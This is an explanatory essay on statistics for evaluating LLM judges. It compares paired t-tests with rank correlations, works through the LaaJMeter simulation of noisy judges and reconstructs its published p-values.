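# Comparing t-tests and rank correlations as measures of LLM judge quality

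## What is an LLM judge, and how can its quality be measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. A developer gives the judge an input, one or more outputs that other models produced for it, and the criteria to apply. The judge may score a single output on a numerical scale, choose between two, or rank several, and some judges also write an explanation. When a judge scores outputs one at a time over a whole benchmark (a fixed set of inputs on which developers test models), it produces a list of numbers, one for each input, or item.

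Developers turned to LLM judges mainly because of cost. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call expert evaluation slow, expensive and hard to scale. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text, so they work badly when many different answers are correct. In *LaajMeter*, Amram, Farchi and colleagues (2025) point out that two correct programs for the same task may have little text in common.

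LLM judges' verdicts now have significant consequences. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's model-training teams use LLM judges when they decide whether to release a model. In AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, a judge's score can directly change what the agent does next.

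LLM judges make mistakes. Many reverse their verdict on a pair of responses when the order of the two is swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which this happened on 25% to 50% of items, depending on the judge. So someone has to measure how good the judge is, which researchers call meta-evaluation. Amram and colleagues reject using a second LLM to grade the first, because someone must then check the second. Meta-evaluation needs a reference from outside the models, either labels from people or outputs whose relative quality the developer already knows.

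### Human labels, and outputs of known quality

To test a judge against human labels, a developer has people and the judge score the same outputs, then measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. According to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on this method and usually reported a correlation with human scores from a public benchmark.

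Chehbouni and colleagues take little reassurance from those correlations because the human scores may themselves be poor measurements. They examine SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies had LLM judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, using definitions of fluency that differed from the original and from each other. These mismatches make it hard to tell what a correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings measures.

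Labels are also scarce where developers might want them most. For example, checking translations from an old programming language requires people who can read that language, and they are few and expensive. Sometimes a project can afford only one expert. Amram and colleagues note that one expert is enough to compare two judges but leaves the passing mark unclear, because without a second expert, nobody knows how much agreement to expect even from a good marker. *Metric Match* (2026) also treats the use of judges when annotations are scarce as an open question.

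The alternative is to give the judge outputs whose order of quality is known in advance and see whether the better ones get higher scores. Fandina and colleagues did this for COBOL, a business programming language still common in old corporate systems. For each input, they produced three outputs of falling quality. Depending on the task, they took the lower tiers from weaker models, made a model favour less likely words, or planted realistic bugs in correct code. They then measured how often a judge gave the better output of a pair a strictly higher score. By choosing among combinations of model and prompt, they raised this share from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks. The principle also applies beyond code. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark called FBI, whose makers deliberately damaged the factual accuracy or reasoning of texts. LLM evaluators often missed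 the damage.

In this approach, the supposedly known quality order can be wrong. A weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, and a planted flaw may turn out to be trivial. To address this, Fandina and colleagues scored every output with two more sensitive LLM evaluators and kept only the inputs on which the average scores fell in the intended order. This filter is sensible, but it makes the choice of test cases depend on LLM judgement.

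A less demanding version needs only two models, one of them known to be better overall, though not necessarily on every item. Amram and colleagues compared the t-test and rank correlation in this setting, using simulated judges whose accuracy they could set.

### Noise and bias, reliability and validity

A judge's score can differ from the true score, the one the output deserves, because of noise or bias. Noise is random error that is independent for each output. Bias is systematic error that recurs across outputs of the same kind. Averaging over many scores reduces noise but not a bias the scores share.

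A judge can give different verdicts when it scores the same responses twice, and this disagreement is noise. Noise can increase with temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. In experiments that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their own verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

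*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a clear example of bias. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. In the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable marks, it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and refused credit for only 0.1% of those that were present. Its total scores were 0.46 points too high on average. Marking another thousand such answers would make the estimate of this bias more precise but would not reduce the bias.

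A judge's reliability is how free of noise its scores are, and its validity is how well they reflect true quality. Following a standard scheme from the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

The usual measure of reliability is test-retest, which checks whether a judge gives the same verdicts when run again on the same items. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges through a large set of trials, and two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also the worst position bias. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge picks the response in each position half of the time; Qwen's rate was off by 0.192 and Gemini's by 0.125. A judge can be both reliable and biased because one that always chose the first response would give the same verdicts on every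 run, regardless of the responses' quality.

To be valid, an LLM judge must change its verdict when the quality of what it judges changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. When an edit preserved the meaning, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed the meaning enough to change the right answer, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

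Any statistic used to grade a judge depends on the items being scored as well as on the judge. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that reflects how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality.

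### The paired t-test

Suppose a judge scores two models, A and B, on the same five items, and the developer already knows that B is better.

| Item | Score for A | Score for B | Difference, B − A | Rank within A | Rank within B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The paired t-test works on the column of differences and ignores everything else. Mathematically it is the same as a one-sample test of whether those differences average zero, as Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains. The statistic is

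t = mean difference ÷ (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of items. The quantity s / √n is the standard error, roughly how far the mean difference would wander from one sample of items to the next.

Here the differences sum to 5, so their mean is 1. Their deviations from it are 0, 1, −3, 0 and 2. The squares of these deviations sum to 14, and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 3.5, so s is about 1.87. The standard error is 1.87 / √5, or 0.84, and t is 1 / 0.84, about 1.20.

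To judge whether 1.20 is large, we convert it to a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis being tested. Here, the hypothesis is that the judge's true mean scores for A and B are equal. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in B's favour, is about 0.15. The two-sided p-value also counts equally large results in A's favour, so it is about 0.30. The one-sided p-value suits a developer who knows beforehand which model ought to win.

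The judge scored B a full point higher on average, but with only five items, that difference is not enough to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05. The p-value of 0.15 is often misread as a 15% chance that the two models are equal. It can't be that probability, because it is calculated by assuming that they are equal.

The standardised effect size does not depend directly on the number of items, whereas the p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. The effect size is the mean difference divided by s, here 1 / 1.87 or about 0.53, and Lakens shows that it also equals t / √n. If the judge had produced the same mean and spread of differences on twenty items, the effect size would still be 0.53, but t would be 2.39 and the one-sided p-value about 0.014.

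Amram and colleagues describe how a developer can use this test to evaluate the judge. People ordinarily use the t-test to help decide whether two models differ. For meta-evaluation, the developer assumes that the models differ and uses the p-value to score the judge. A good judge should produce a small p-value, while a poor one may miss the difference and produce a large one.

They also try a simpler measure, the ordering rate, which is the share of items on which the judge scores the better model at least as high as the worse one. In the example, it is four out of five, or 80%. Ties count as successes, so a judge that gave every output the same score would reach 100%. For this reason, Fandina and colleagues require a strictly higher score in their own test.

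### Kendall's τ, Spearman's ρ and Pearson's r

Kendall's τ (tau) ignores the size of the scores and looks only at order. Take any two items. If the judge puts them in the same order for model A as for model B, the pair is concordant; if it reverses them, the pair is discordant. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1) / 2)

where the denominator is the number of possible pairs. The statistic runs from −1, for two lists in exactly opposite orders, to 1, for two in the same order, and its expected value is 0 for unrelated lists.

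Five items make ten pairs. A's scores rise with each item from 1 to 5. B's do too, except that B gives item 2 a 17 and item 3 a 16, so that pair is discordant and the other nine are concordant. τ is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so with ties this simple formula cannot reach 1 even for two identical lists. A judge that scores on a short scale produces many ties. Li and colleagues, for instance, had their judge give whole numbers from 1 to 5 for summaries and from 1 to 3 for another task. The usual fix is τ-b, a version of the formula that shrinks the denominator to account for tied pairs.

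Spearman's ρ (rho) also uses order alone but measures how far each item moves between the two rankings. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Items 2 and 3 each move by one place and the rest stay put, so the squares sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Because the formula squares the displacements, one item that jumps from bottom to top costs far more than several small swaps. The values of τ and ρ are not interchangeable, and a passing mark set for one does not carry over to the other.

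Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Pearson's r is the covariance of the two lists of raw scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how close the points are to a straight line. In the example it is about 0.94. None of the three correlations changes if a judge adds the same amount to every score. The totals from Zhu's generous judge were almost half a point too high on average, yet they correlated with the correct totals at r = 0.921.

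So t and τ bear on separate questions about the same ten numbers. From t one learns whether the judge scores B higher than A, by a margin that luck would seldom produce. From τ one learns whether the judge orders the items alike for both models, whichever model it scores higher. A small change to the table pulls them apart. Add 10 to every score for B, and t leaps from 1.20 to about 13 while τ stays at 0.8. Now go back to the original scores and hand B's five numbers out in the reverse order, so that item 1 gets 27 and item 5 gets 13. The mean difference is still exactly 1, but τ falls to −0.8. (The t statistic falls as well, to 0.22, because the item-by-item differences are now widely scattered.)

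### Cross-model τ and judge-truth τ

The τ of 0.8 in the example compares one judge's scores for two models on the same items. Amram and colleagues use this measure, called cross-model τ, to grade judges. They reason that some inputs are harder than others, so model B will tend to do badly on the same items as model A. An accurate judge should therefore rank the items similarly for both models, and noise in a judge's scores should make the two rankings less alike. This approach is attractive because it needs no human labels, but it assumes that the same items are hard for both models.

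Far more often, researchers who report a rank correlation for an LLM judge mean judge-truth τ, which uses the same formula but takes one of the two lists of scores from outside the judge. Li and colleagues, for example, compute Kendall's τ between a judge's scores and the scores that human experts gave to the same outputs.

Judge-truth τ and cross-model τ can differ widely. Suppose experts had scored model A's five outputs 20, 14, 23, 11 and 17, while the judge gave them 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24. Four pairs are concordant and six discordant, so judge-truth τ is −0.2, slightly worse than guessing. Cross-model τ for the same judge is still 0.8, because it doesn't use the experts' scores. It measures a kind of consistency, so using it as evidence of accuracy requires an argument.

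"Rank correlation" can also mean comparing how whole systems are ranked. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of LLM labels for how relevant passages were to search queries. They compared individual labels with human ones using Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, two measures of agreement that correct for chance. They used τ and ρ only to check whether the LLM's labels put the competing search systems in the same order as the human labels did. Each system's score pools many labels, so errors on single passages can partly cancel. Many of the 42 sets ranked the systems consistently but differed in how generously they scored.

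## How are judges of known accuracy simulated?

Testing whether the t-test or τ better separates good judges from bad ones requires judges of known quality. The quality of real LLM judges isn't known in advance, so Amram and colleagues at IBM simulate judges instead. Their framework, LaaJMeter ("LaaJ" is short for LLM-as-a-judge), starts with a list of true scores and uses formulas to distort them by chosen amounts. The August 2025 version, which was revised in November, describes the design for one use case, translating a legacy programming language into a modern one. The simulation uses only scores, so it involves no actual code or language model.

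### From one list of scores to 41 models

Amram and colleagues simulated 100 items, a typical size for their own benchmarks. Each item is only an index number with a score from 0 to 30. For the base model, M0, they drew 100 true scores from the score distribution of a real LLM judge they had built for code translation. This gives the true scores a plausible shape, but the team does not report how accurate that judge was. If it was noisy, its scores were more spread out than the quality of the translations, and the simulated true scores have the same extra spread.

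They built the other models from M0 in small steps. To get M1, they added a point to each item's score with probability p and subtracted a point otherwise, keeping scores between 0 and 30. They chose p so that the expected mean rose by 0.5. When no scores are at the ends of the scale, p is 0.75, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If some items are already at 30, p has to be higher, because their scores can only stay the same or fall. Twenty steps up and twenty steps down from M0 give 41 models, M−20 to M20. The model distance between two models is the number of steps between them, so models at distance 4 differ by about 2 points in mean true score.

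M1 is better than M0 overall but worse on roughly a quarter of the items, which is how a new version of a real model often behaves. The simulation is less realistic in that no item's true score differs by more than one point between neighbouring models, so almost exactly the same items are hard for both. Cross-model τ depends on this similarity, which is built into the simulation. Two successive versions of one translator might be this similar, but two models from different companies may well not be.

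### Ten judges with chosen weak spots

In the experience of Amram and colleagues, a competent judge handles simple cases well but does badly on particular features of the code, such as uncommon commands, and these features differ from judge to judge. To imitate this, they set aside 20 simple items that every simulated judge scores accurately, and split the other 80 into ten sets of eight. Judge L1 does badly on one set, L2 on two, and so on up to L10, which does badly on all ten. They pick each judge's weak sets at random, so L2's two need not include L1's.

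On an item that the judge handles well:

judge's score = true score + noise, with noise from N(0, 1)

On an item in one of its weak sets:

judge's score = true score + bias + noise, with bias from N(0, 2) and noise from N(0, 5)

N stands for the normal distribution, or bell curve. The first number is its mean and the second describes its spread. The simulation draws new noise for every output but draws the bias only once per set, so all eight items share the same bias, whichever model produced the output.

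Suppose an item contains an uncommon command, and M0's translation of it deserves 18 while M1's deserves 19. Suppose also that the item is outside L1's only weak set. If L1's noise is +0.6 for M0 and −0.3 for M1, its scores are 18.6 and 18.7, which are in the right order but only 0.1 apart. L10 is weak on every set. If its bias is −2 and its noise is +4 for M0 and −3 for M1, its scores are 20 and 14, so the worse translation scores six points higher. The noise caused this reversal, since the bias alone would have given scores of 16 and 17.

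Those draws are only an illustration. If the 5 in N(0, 5) is a standard deviation, L1 would order this pair correctly in about 76% of draws and L10 in about 56%.

The formulas leave out several features of real judging. Scores are not rounded or capped, so an output that deserves 29 can receive 36.4, and ties almost never happen, though they are common with real judges that give whole numbers. The biases average zero across sets, so none of the ten judges is designed to be consistently generous, as the judge in Zhu's science-marking experiment was. Every model gets the same bias on the same item, so no simulated judge can favour one model's style over another's.

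### What the paper leaves unstated

Amram and colleagues do not say whether the 5 in N(0, 5) is a standard deviation or a variance, and both conventions are common. The choice matters a good deal for the worst judges. The table gives each judge's typical error in points (the square root of its expected squared error over all 100 items) under each reading.

| Judge | Items in weak sets | Typical error if 2 and 5 are standard deviations | Typical error if they are variances |
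|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| L5 | 40 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| L10 | 80 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

They also do not state whether their t-test is paired or whether its p-values are one-sided. Readers can check all three choices against the published p-values, because the design determines what those p-values should be on average.

For L10 and two neighbouring models, the true differences between the models vary from item to item with a variance of 0.75. Noise adds a variance of 2 on each well-judged item (1 for each of the two outputs) and, if 5 is a standard deviation, 50 on each badly judged one. With 20 well-judged items and 80 badly judged ones, the noise variance averages 40.4. Adding the 0.75 gives a total variance of about 41.2, so the standard deviation of the differences is 6.4, the standard error on 100 items is 0.64, and t should be around 0.5 / 0.64, or 0.78. Across runs, t varies around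 that value with a standard deviation of about 1. The one-sided p-value, averaged over that variation, is 0.29.

The same calculation gives 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Amram and colleagues report 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05 at distances 1, 2 and 3. Two-sided p-values would have averaged 0.41, 0.24 and 0.10. If 5 were a variance, the one-sided averages would have been 0.12, 0.01 and nearly zero. An unpaired test does not fit either. The spread between easy and hard items would have inflated every judge's standard error, so L1 could hardly have reached its reported 0.07 at distance 1, where the paired calculation gives 0.08. Almost certainly, then, the test was paired and one-sided and 5 was a standard deviation. The calculation fits less well for L3 at distance 1, where it gives 0.17 and the paper reports 0.11, perhaps because it ignores the limits at 0 and 30 or because the simulation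 used few repetitions.

The paper also doesn't report the number of repetitions or the spread of results around each average p-value and τ. This omission is harder to repair, and I think it is more serious for anyone who wants to use the results. A developer with one real judge and one benchmark gets a single p-value and a single τ. By the calculation above, L10 at distance 1 would give a p-value under 0.05 in about one run in five, and in another one in five it would score the worse model higher on average. L1 would give a p-value above 0.05 in about four runs in ten. The average p-values of 0.29 and 0.07 don't show this variation.

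### How noisy are real judges?

The noise levels in LaaJMeter come from its makers' experience. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides data to compare them with. The study collected over 10,000 judgments from two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks in ten categories, with two answers per task. Each judge scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, and separately chose between the two answers 50 times.

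Yagubyan summarised the noise in the repeated scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from rerunning the judge. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With the two judges pooled, noise made up 44.7% of the variance and had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

Converting 0.60 from a scale nine points wide to the simulation's scale, which is thirty points wide, gives 2.0. Averaged over all 100 items in the same way, the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 for L1, 2.2 for L2 and 4.5 for L10. On this measure the two OpenAI judges look similar to L2, near the good end of the range.

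The 44.7% figure suggests a much worse judge. L10's noise would make up that share of the variance on a benchmark whose noise-free scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, and a smaller share on one with more varied items. The two comparisons disagree because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. With so little real difference between answers, modest noise makes up a large share of the variance. Zhu's reliability coefficient changed with the choice of items for the same reason. The absolute figure is the better guide to the simulation, although it may be too low for middling answers, because a score near 9.3 has little room to rise.

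Another mismatch is that rerunning a judge on one answer reveals only the part of its error that changes between runs. GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority choice in 2.8% of trials at temperature 0 and 13.3% at temperature 1; for GPT-4.1-mini the figures were 7.9% and 13.9%. A judge that gave the same verdict on every run could still misread one translation in one way and the next in another. LaaJMeter's noise includes such mistakes because it is drawn afresh for each output, so the rerun figure is best read as a lower bound on the noise the simulation should contain. In the study that reported these rerun figures, switching to an equivalent prompt with different wording also changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases, which rerunning the original prompt could not have revealed.

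Amram and colleagues built weak spots into LaaJMeter, so that each judge has trouble mainly with certain kinds of item, and these differ between judges. Yagubyan's results give this some support. On coding tasks, GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority choice 39% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 22%. On reasoning, the rates were 11% and 32%, and on knowledge questions both were below 5%. The evidence is thin, because most categories had two or three questions and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers at random, so some of the changed choices may come from position bias.

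### Damaging real texts by known amounts

A simulation made only of numbers can leave out whatever its designer didn't think of. The other approach uses real texts and real evaluators, and controls the quality of the texts. Fandina and colleagues, whose COBOL tests came up earlier, controlled the quality of program summaries in fine steps. They copied the first 70% or 40% of a good summary and had a second model continue from there, using a modified decoding procedure that pushed it towards less likely words. In a harder round, they copied 80% or 60%. On a 100-point scale, the average drop from the best tier to the middle one shrank from 11.8 points to 7.3, and the drop from the middle to the worst shrank from 18.4 to 13.0.

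They then tested twelve judges (six models, each with two prompts). The first round eliminated four, including both versions of a small Llama model. The three judges that went on to the harder round all did worse there, as intended, but were still too close to tell apart.

Fandina and colleagues filtered out cases whose quality order looked wrong, and only 147 of the 285 programs in the summary task remained after the first round. One LLM scored each output given its input, and another scored how well the input could be recovered from the output. The removed cases were presumably mostly subtle ones, where a good judge can best show its advantage. The two models used for filtering, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium, were also among the judges being compared, and both finished in the top three. They may be good judges, but this test can't establish that, because the filtering had already removed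 the cases where they disagreed with the expected quality order.

A more basic limitation of damaged texts for choosing a statistic is that the researcher knows which output is better but not which judge is better. If the t-test ranked one of the twelve judges first and τ ranked another first, nothing in the data would show which statistic was right. In LaaJMeter, L1 is better than L10 by construction, so a researcher can check which statistic ranks them correctly.

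Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, address this by checking their results against human ratings. They had an LLM rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). They then scored the rewrites with seven automatic metrics, such as BLEU and the learned metric COMET, in several configurations each. They ranked the metrics by how consistently their scores fell as the damage rose, measured with Spearman's ρ. Separately, they ranked the same metrics by agreement with human ratings on existing benchmarks. The correlation between the two rankings, which they call meta-correlation, shows whether testing on damaged texts identifies the same good metrics as human ratings do.

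The meta-correlation was sometimes high, reaching 0.96 for questions in Czech, but it never exceeded 0.49 for translation from English to Czech. For news summaries, it was 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B did the damage with examples in its prompt and 0.04 in one of the runs with Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of damaging model can change the result substantially. None of the metrics was a general-purpose LLM prompted to act as a judge. Eigler and colleagues warn that circularity becomes critical when the judge and the damaging model are the same.

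One of their best results, meta-correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, also came partly from an accident. The standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE failed on the Ukrainian texts. When some of the metrics being ranked are obviously broken, any sensible method will get much of the ranking right. LaaJMeter's ten judges span a wide range too, from 8 badly judged items to 80. A statistic could easily separate L1 from L10 and still be of little use for separating L3 from L4, which is closer to the choice that Fandina and colleagues faced with their top three.

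## Why does the t-test stop separating good judges from bad ones?

Amram and colleagues ran the t-test for each of the ten simulated judges on pairs of models from 1 to 10 steps apart, with 100 items per pair. A small p-value counts in the judge's favour. The table gives the average p-values they report for distances 1 to 5. Every average for distances 5 to 10 is 0.00.

| Judge | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
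|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L2 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L4 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L7 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L9 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
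| L10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Amram and colleagues conclude that the t-test "lacks sensitivity to LaaJ quality" and is unsuitable for meta-evaluation in this setting, because every judge gets a significant result once the models are more than two steps apart, although L10's p-value of 0.05 at distance 3 is borderline. At distance 5, the models differ by only 2.5 points on a 30-point scale, and the results in the table already don't distinguish L1 from L10.

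The results at distance 1 fit that conclusion less well. The p-values there rise from 0.07 to 0.29 almost exactly in order of judge quality, with only L8 and L9 swapped, so on average the test does separate the judges when the models are close. The problem is the usual 0.05 cut-off. Every judge averages above it at distance 1, and none does at distance 3. It divides the judges only at distance 2, where L1 to L5 average below it and L8 to L10 above.

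### Reconstructing the p-values

Amram and colleagues give no formula for these numbers, but their design is simple enough to work one out. The earlier calculation for L10 and two neighbouring models extends to any judge at any distance.

All ten judges have the same expected mean difference between the two models' scores, half a point per step, which is the correct value. Noise averages zero, and a judge's bias on an item is the same for both models, so subtracting one score from the other removes the bias. L10 is therefore no more likely than L1 to overstate or understate the gap.

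The judges differ only in how widely their differences scatter around that mean. Part of the scatter is real: the true differences have a variance of 0.75 per step, or 0.75d at distance d. The rest is noise, with a variance, as before, of 2 on an item the judge handles well and 50 on an item in a weak set. Judge Lj has 8j weak items out of 100, so its noise variance averages 2 + 3.84j. With 100 items the expected t is then

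t = 5d ÷ √(0.75d + 2 + 3.84j)

Turning this into an average p-value takes one more step, because t varies from run to run and the p-value varies with it. Vexler (2020), in *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*, gives a convenient rule. The expected p-value is the probability that a test statistic drawn from a world with no difference is at least as large as one drawn from the world as it is. With 100 items, the first is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second is the same but centred on t. Subtract the second from the first and the result has mean −t and variance 2, so

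average one-sided p-value = Φ(−t / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The formula reproduces four published average p-values from outside the LLM literature. *The Behavior of the P-Value When the Alternative Hypothesis Is True* (Hung, O'Neill and colleagues, 1997) tabulates average p-values for a one-sided test when the true effect is a third of a standard deviation. The averages are 0.181 with 15 observations, 0.098 with 30, 0.034 with 60 and 0.018 with 80.

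The table below shows its results for the simulated judges at distance 1. The last column has ten times as many items, with the same mix of easy and hard ones.

| Judge | Standard deviation of differences | Expected t, 100 items | Published average p | Calculated average p | Calculated average p, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.57 | 1.95 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| L2 | 3.23 | 1.55 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
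| L5 | 4.69 | 1.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| L8 | 5.79 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| L10 | 6.41 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The formula's agreement with the published values for L1 and L10 is consistent with the earlier interpretation of the test as paired and one-sided. The L10 values also agree at distances 4 and 5, where the formula gives 0.02 and 0.00 and the published values are 0.01 and 0.00.

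The reconstruction reproduces the overall shape of the table, but it fits the judges in between less well. The calculated figure is too high for every judge from L2 to L9 at distance 1, most of all for L2. The limits at 0 and 30 can't be the main reason, because they affect the real scatter between the models, and removing that term altogether only lowers L2's figure from 0.14 to 0.13. A small number of repetitions might explain the errors, though chance alone would seldom push all eight figures in the same direction.

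The average p-value can be much higher than a typical one. When there is a real difference, p-values bunch near zero, and a few large ones pull the average up. In Hung and colleagues' example with 30 observations, the average was 0.098 but the median was 0.034. For L1, the best judge, at distance 1, the calculated average is 0.08 and the median is about 0.03, so it passes more often than not. For L10, the worst judge, at distance 3, the average is 0.05 and the median is about 0.01, and it would pass in roughly three runs out of four.

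### Noise, gap and number of items in a single figure

Written for any number of items n, the expected t is

t = √n × mean gap between the models ÷ standard deviation of the differences

Only the last term depends on the judge, and even that term includes some real scatter between the models. A p-value computed from t combines all the terms, so it may be small because the judge is precise, the models are far apart, or the benchmark is long.

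In the published table, L1, the best judge, averages 0.07 at distance 1, while L10, the worst, averages 0.05 at distance 3. A developer who tested L1 on two close versions of a translator and L10 on two versions further apart would, on average, get a slightly better result for L10.

The number of items has the same effect. The last column of the table of calculated values changes only the number of items, and the average p-value of L10, the worst judge, falls from 0.29 to 0.04. With 1,000 items, L10 would reach significance in about four runs out of five, even on models only one step apart. With 10,000, its expected t would be 7.8 and it would almost always reach significance. With only 25 items, L1 would have an average p-value of about 0.25, similar to that of L6 or L7 with 100.

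At distance 1, the variance of L10's differences is about 6.2 times that of L1's, so L10 needs about 620 items to match the expected t that L1 gets from 100. Needing more items is a real disadvantage of a bad judge, and it may be the most important one for someone who wants to compare models. But LLM judges are popular because another 500 judgments are cheap, and a developer who can afford them can get a small p-value from almost any judge whose errors average out.

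The t-test separates good judges from bad ones only when the two models differ in quality, but not by too much. If the models were equally good, the p-values of every judge in the simulation, good or bad, would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and would average 0.5. Hung and colleagues note that this even spread holds whatever the sample size. If the models are far apart, every judge's p-value is close to zero. By the formula, the difference between L10's average p-value and L1's is 0.21 at distance 1, 0.13 at distance 2, 0.05 at distance 3 and less than 0.01 at distance 5.

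With 100 items, the difference is close to its largest at distance 1, so the distance-1 column of the published table shows the average p-value near its best. With 1,000 items, the most informative distance would shrink to about a third of a step, or a sixth of a point on the 30-point scale. To choose two real models that far apart, a developer would have to know the true gap between them that precisely, and would then have little need for the judge.

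Even at the best distance, a single run is weak evidence of which judge is better. If L1 and L10 each score the same two neighbouring models once, L10 gets the smaller p-value about one time in five. Between L5 and L10, this happens about two times in five, so the comparison is little better than chance.

The judge's bias on an item also has no effect on t or the p-value, however large the bias is, because it cancels between the two models. A simulated judge that is ten points too generous on some sets of items and ten points too harsh on others, but has low noise everywhere, would have an average p-value of about 0.02 at distance 1, the same as a judge with no weak sets. L10 looks worse than L1 in the published table only because it is noisier.

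### A hypothesis about the models

The null hypothesis is that the two models have equal mean scores, so rejecting it supports only the claim that the judge tends to score one of them higher. With enough items, any judge with even a slight tendency to prefer better outputs will pass this test.

Statisticians have long warned about this problem, mostly in drug and psychology research. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the American Statistical Association's formal statement and says that nothing in it is new. One of the statement's principles is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. Even a tiny effect will produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurements are precise enough. In meta-evaluation, the judge is the measuring instrument, so the developer wants to isolate the precision of measurement, but effect size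 and sample size can hide its influence on the p-value.

Amram and colleagues' approach resembles a legitimate use of average p-values, which Vexler traces to Dempster and Schatzoff in 1965. *P-Values as Random variables; Expected P-Values* (Sackrowitz and Samuel-Cahn, 1999) developed the idea as a way to compare statistical tests, such as the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test, without first fixing a significance level. The test with the smaller expected p-value is better. The same reasoning applies to judges and supports the distance-1 column of the table, because with the same models and the same number of items, a smaller average p-value means a less noisy judge. But an average needs many repetitions, and the comparison needs everything except the judge to stay fixed. A simulation easily meets both conditions. A developer with one benchmark and one p-value doesn't meet the first, and comparing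 that p-value with a universal threshold such as 0.05 violates the second.

People who validate health questionnaires have faced almost the same problem. They often test a questionnaire on two groups that ought to differ, or on the same patients before and after a change, much as a developer tests a judge on two models whose order is already known. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports the advice of a 43-member international panel. The panel recommended against using p-values when comparing groups, because significance depends on group size. It called the paired t-test inappropriate for measuring change, because the test shows significant change rather than valid change and also depends on sample size. The panel wanted researchers to state beforehand how large a difference a valid questionnaire should find.

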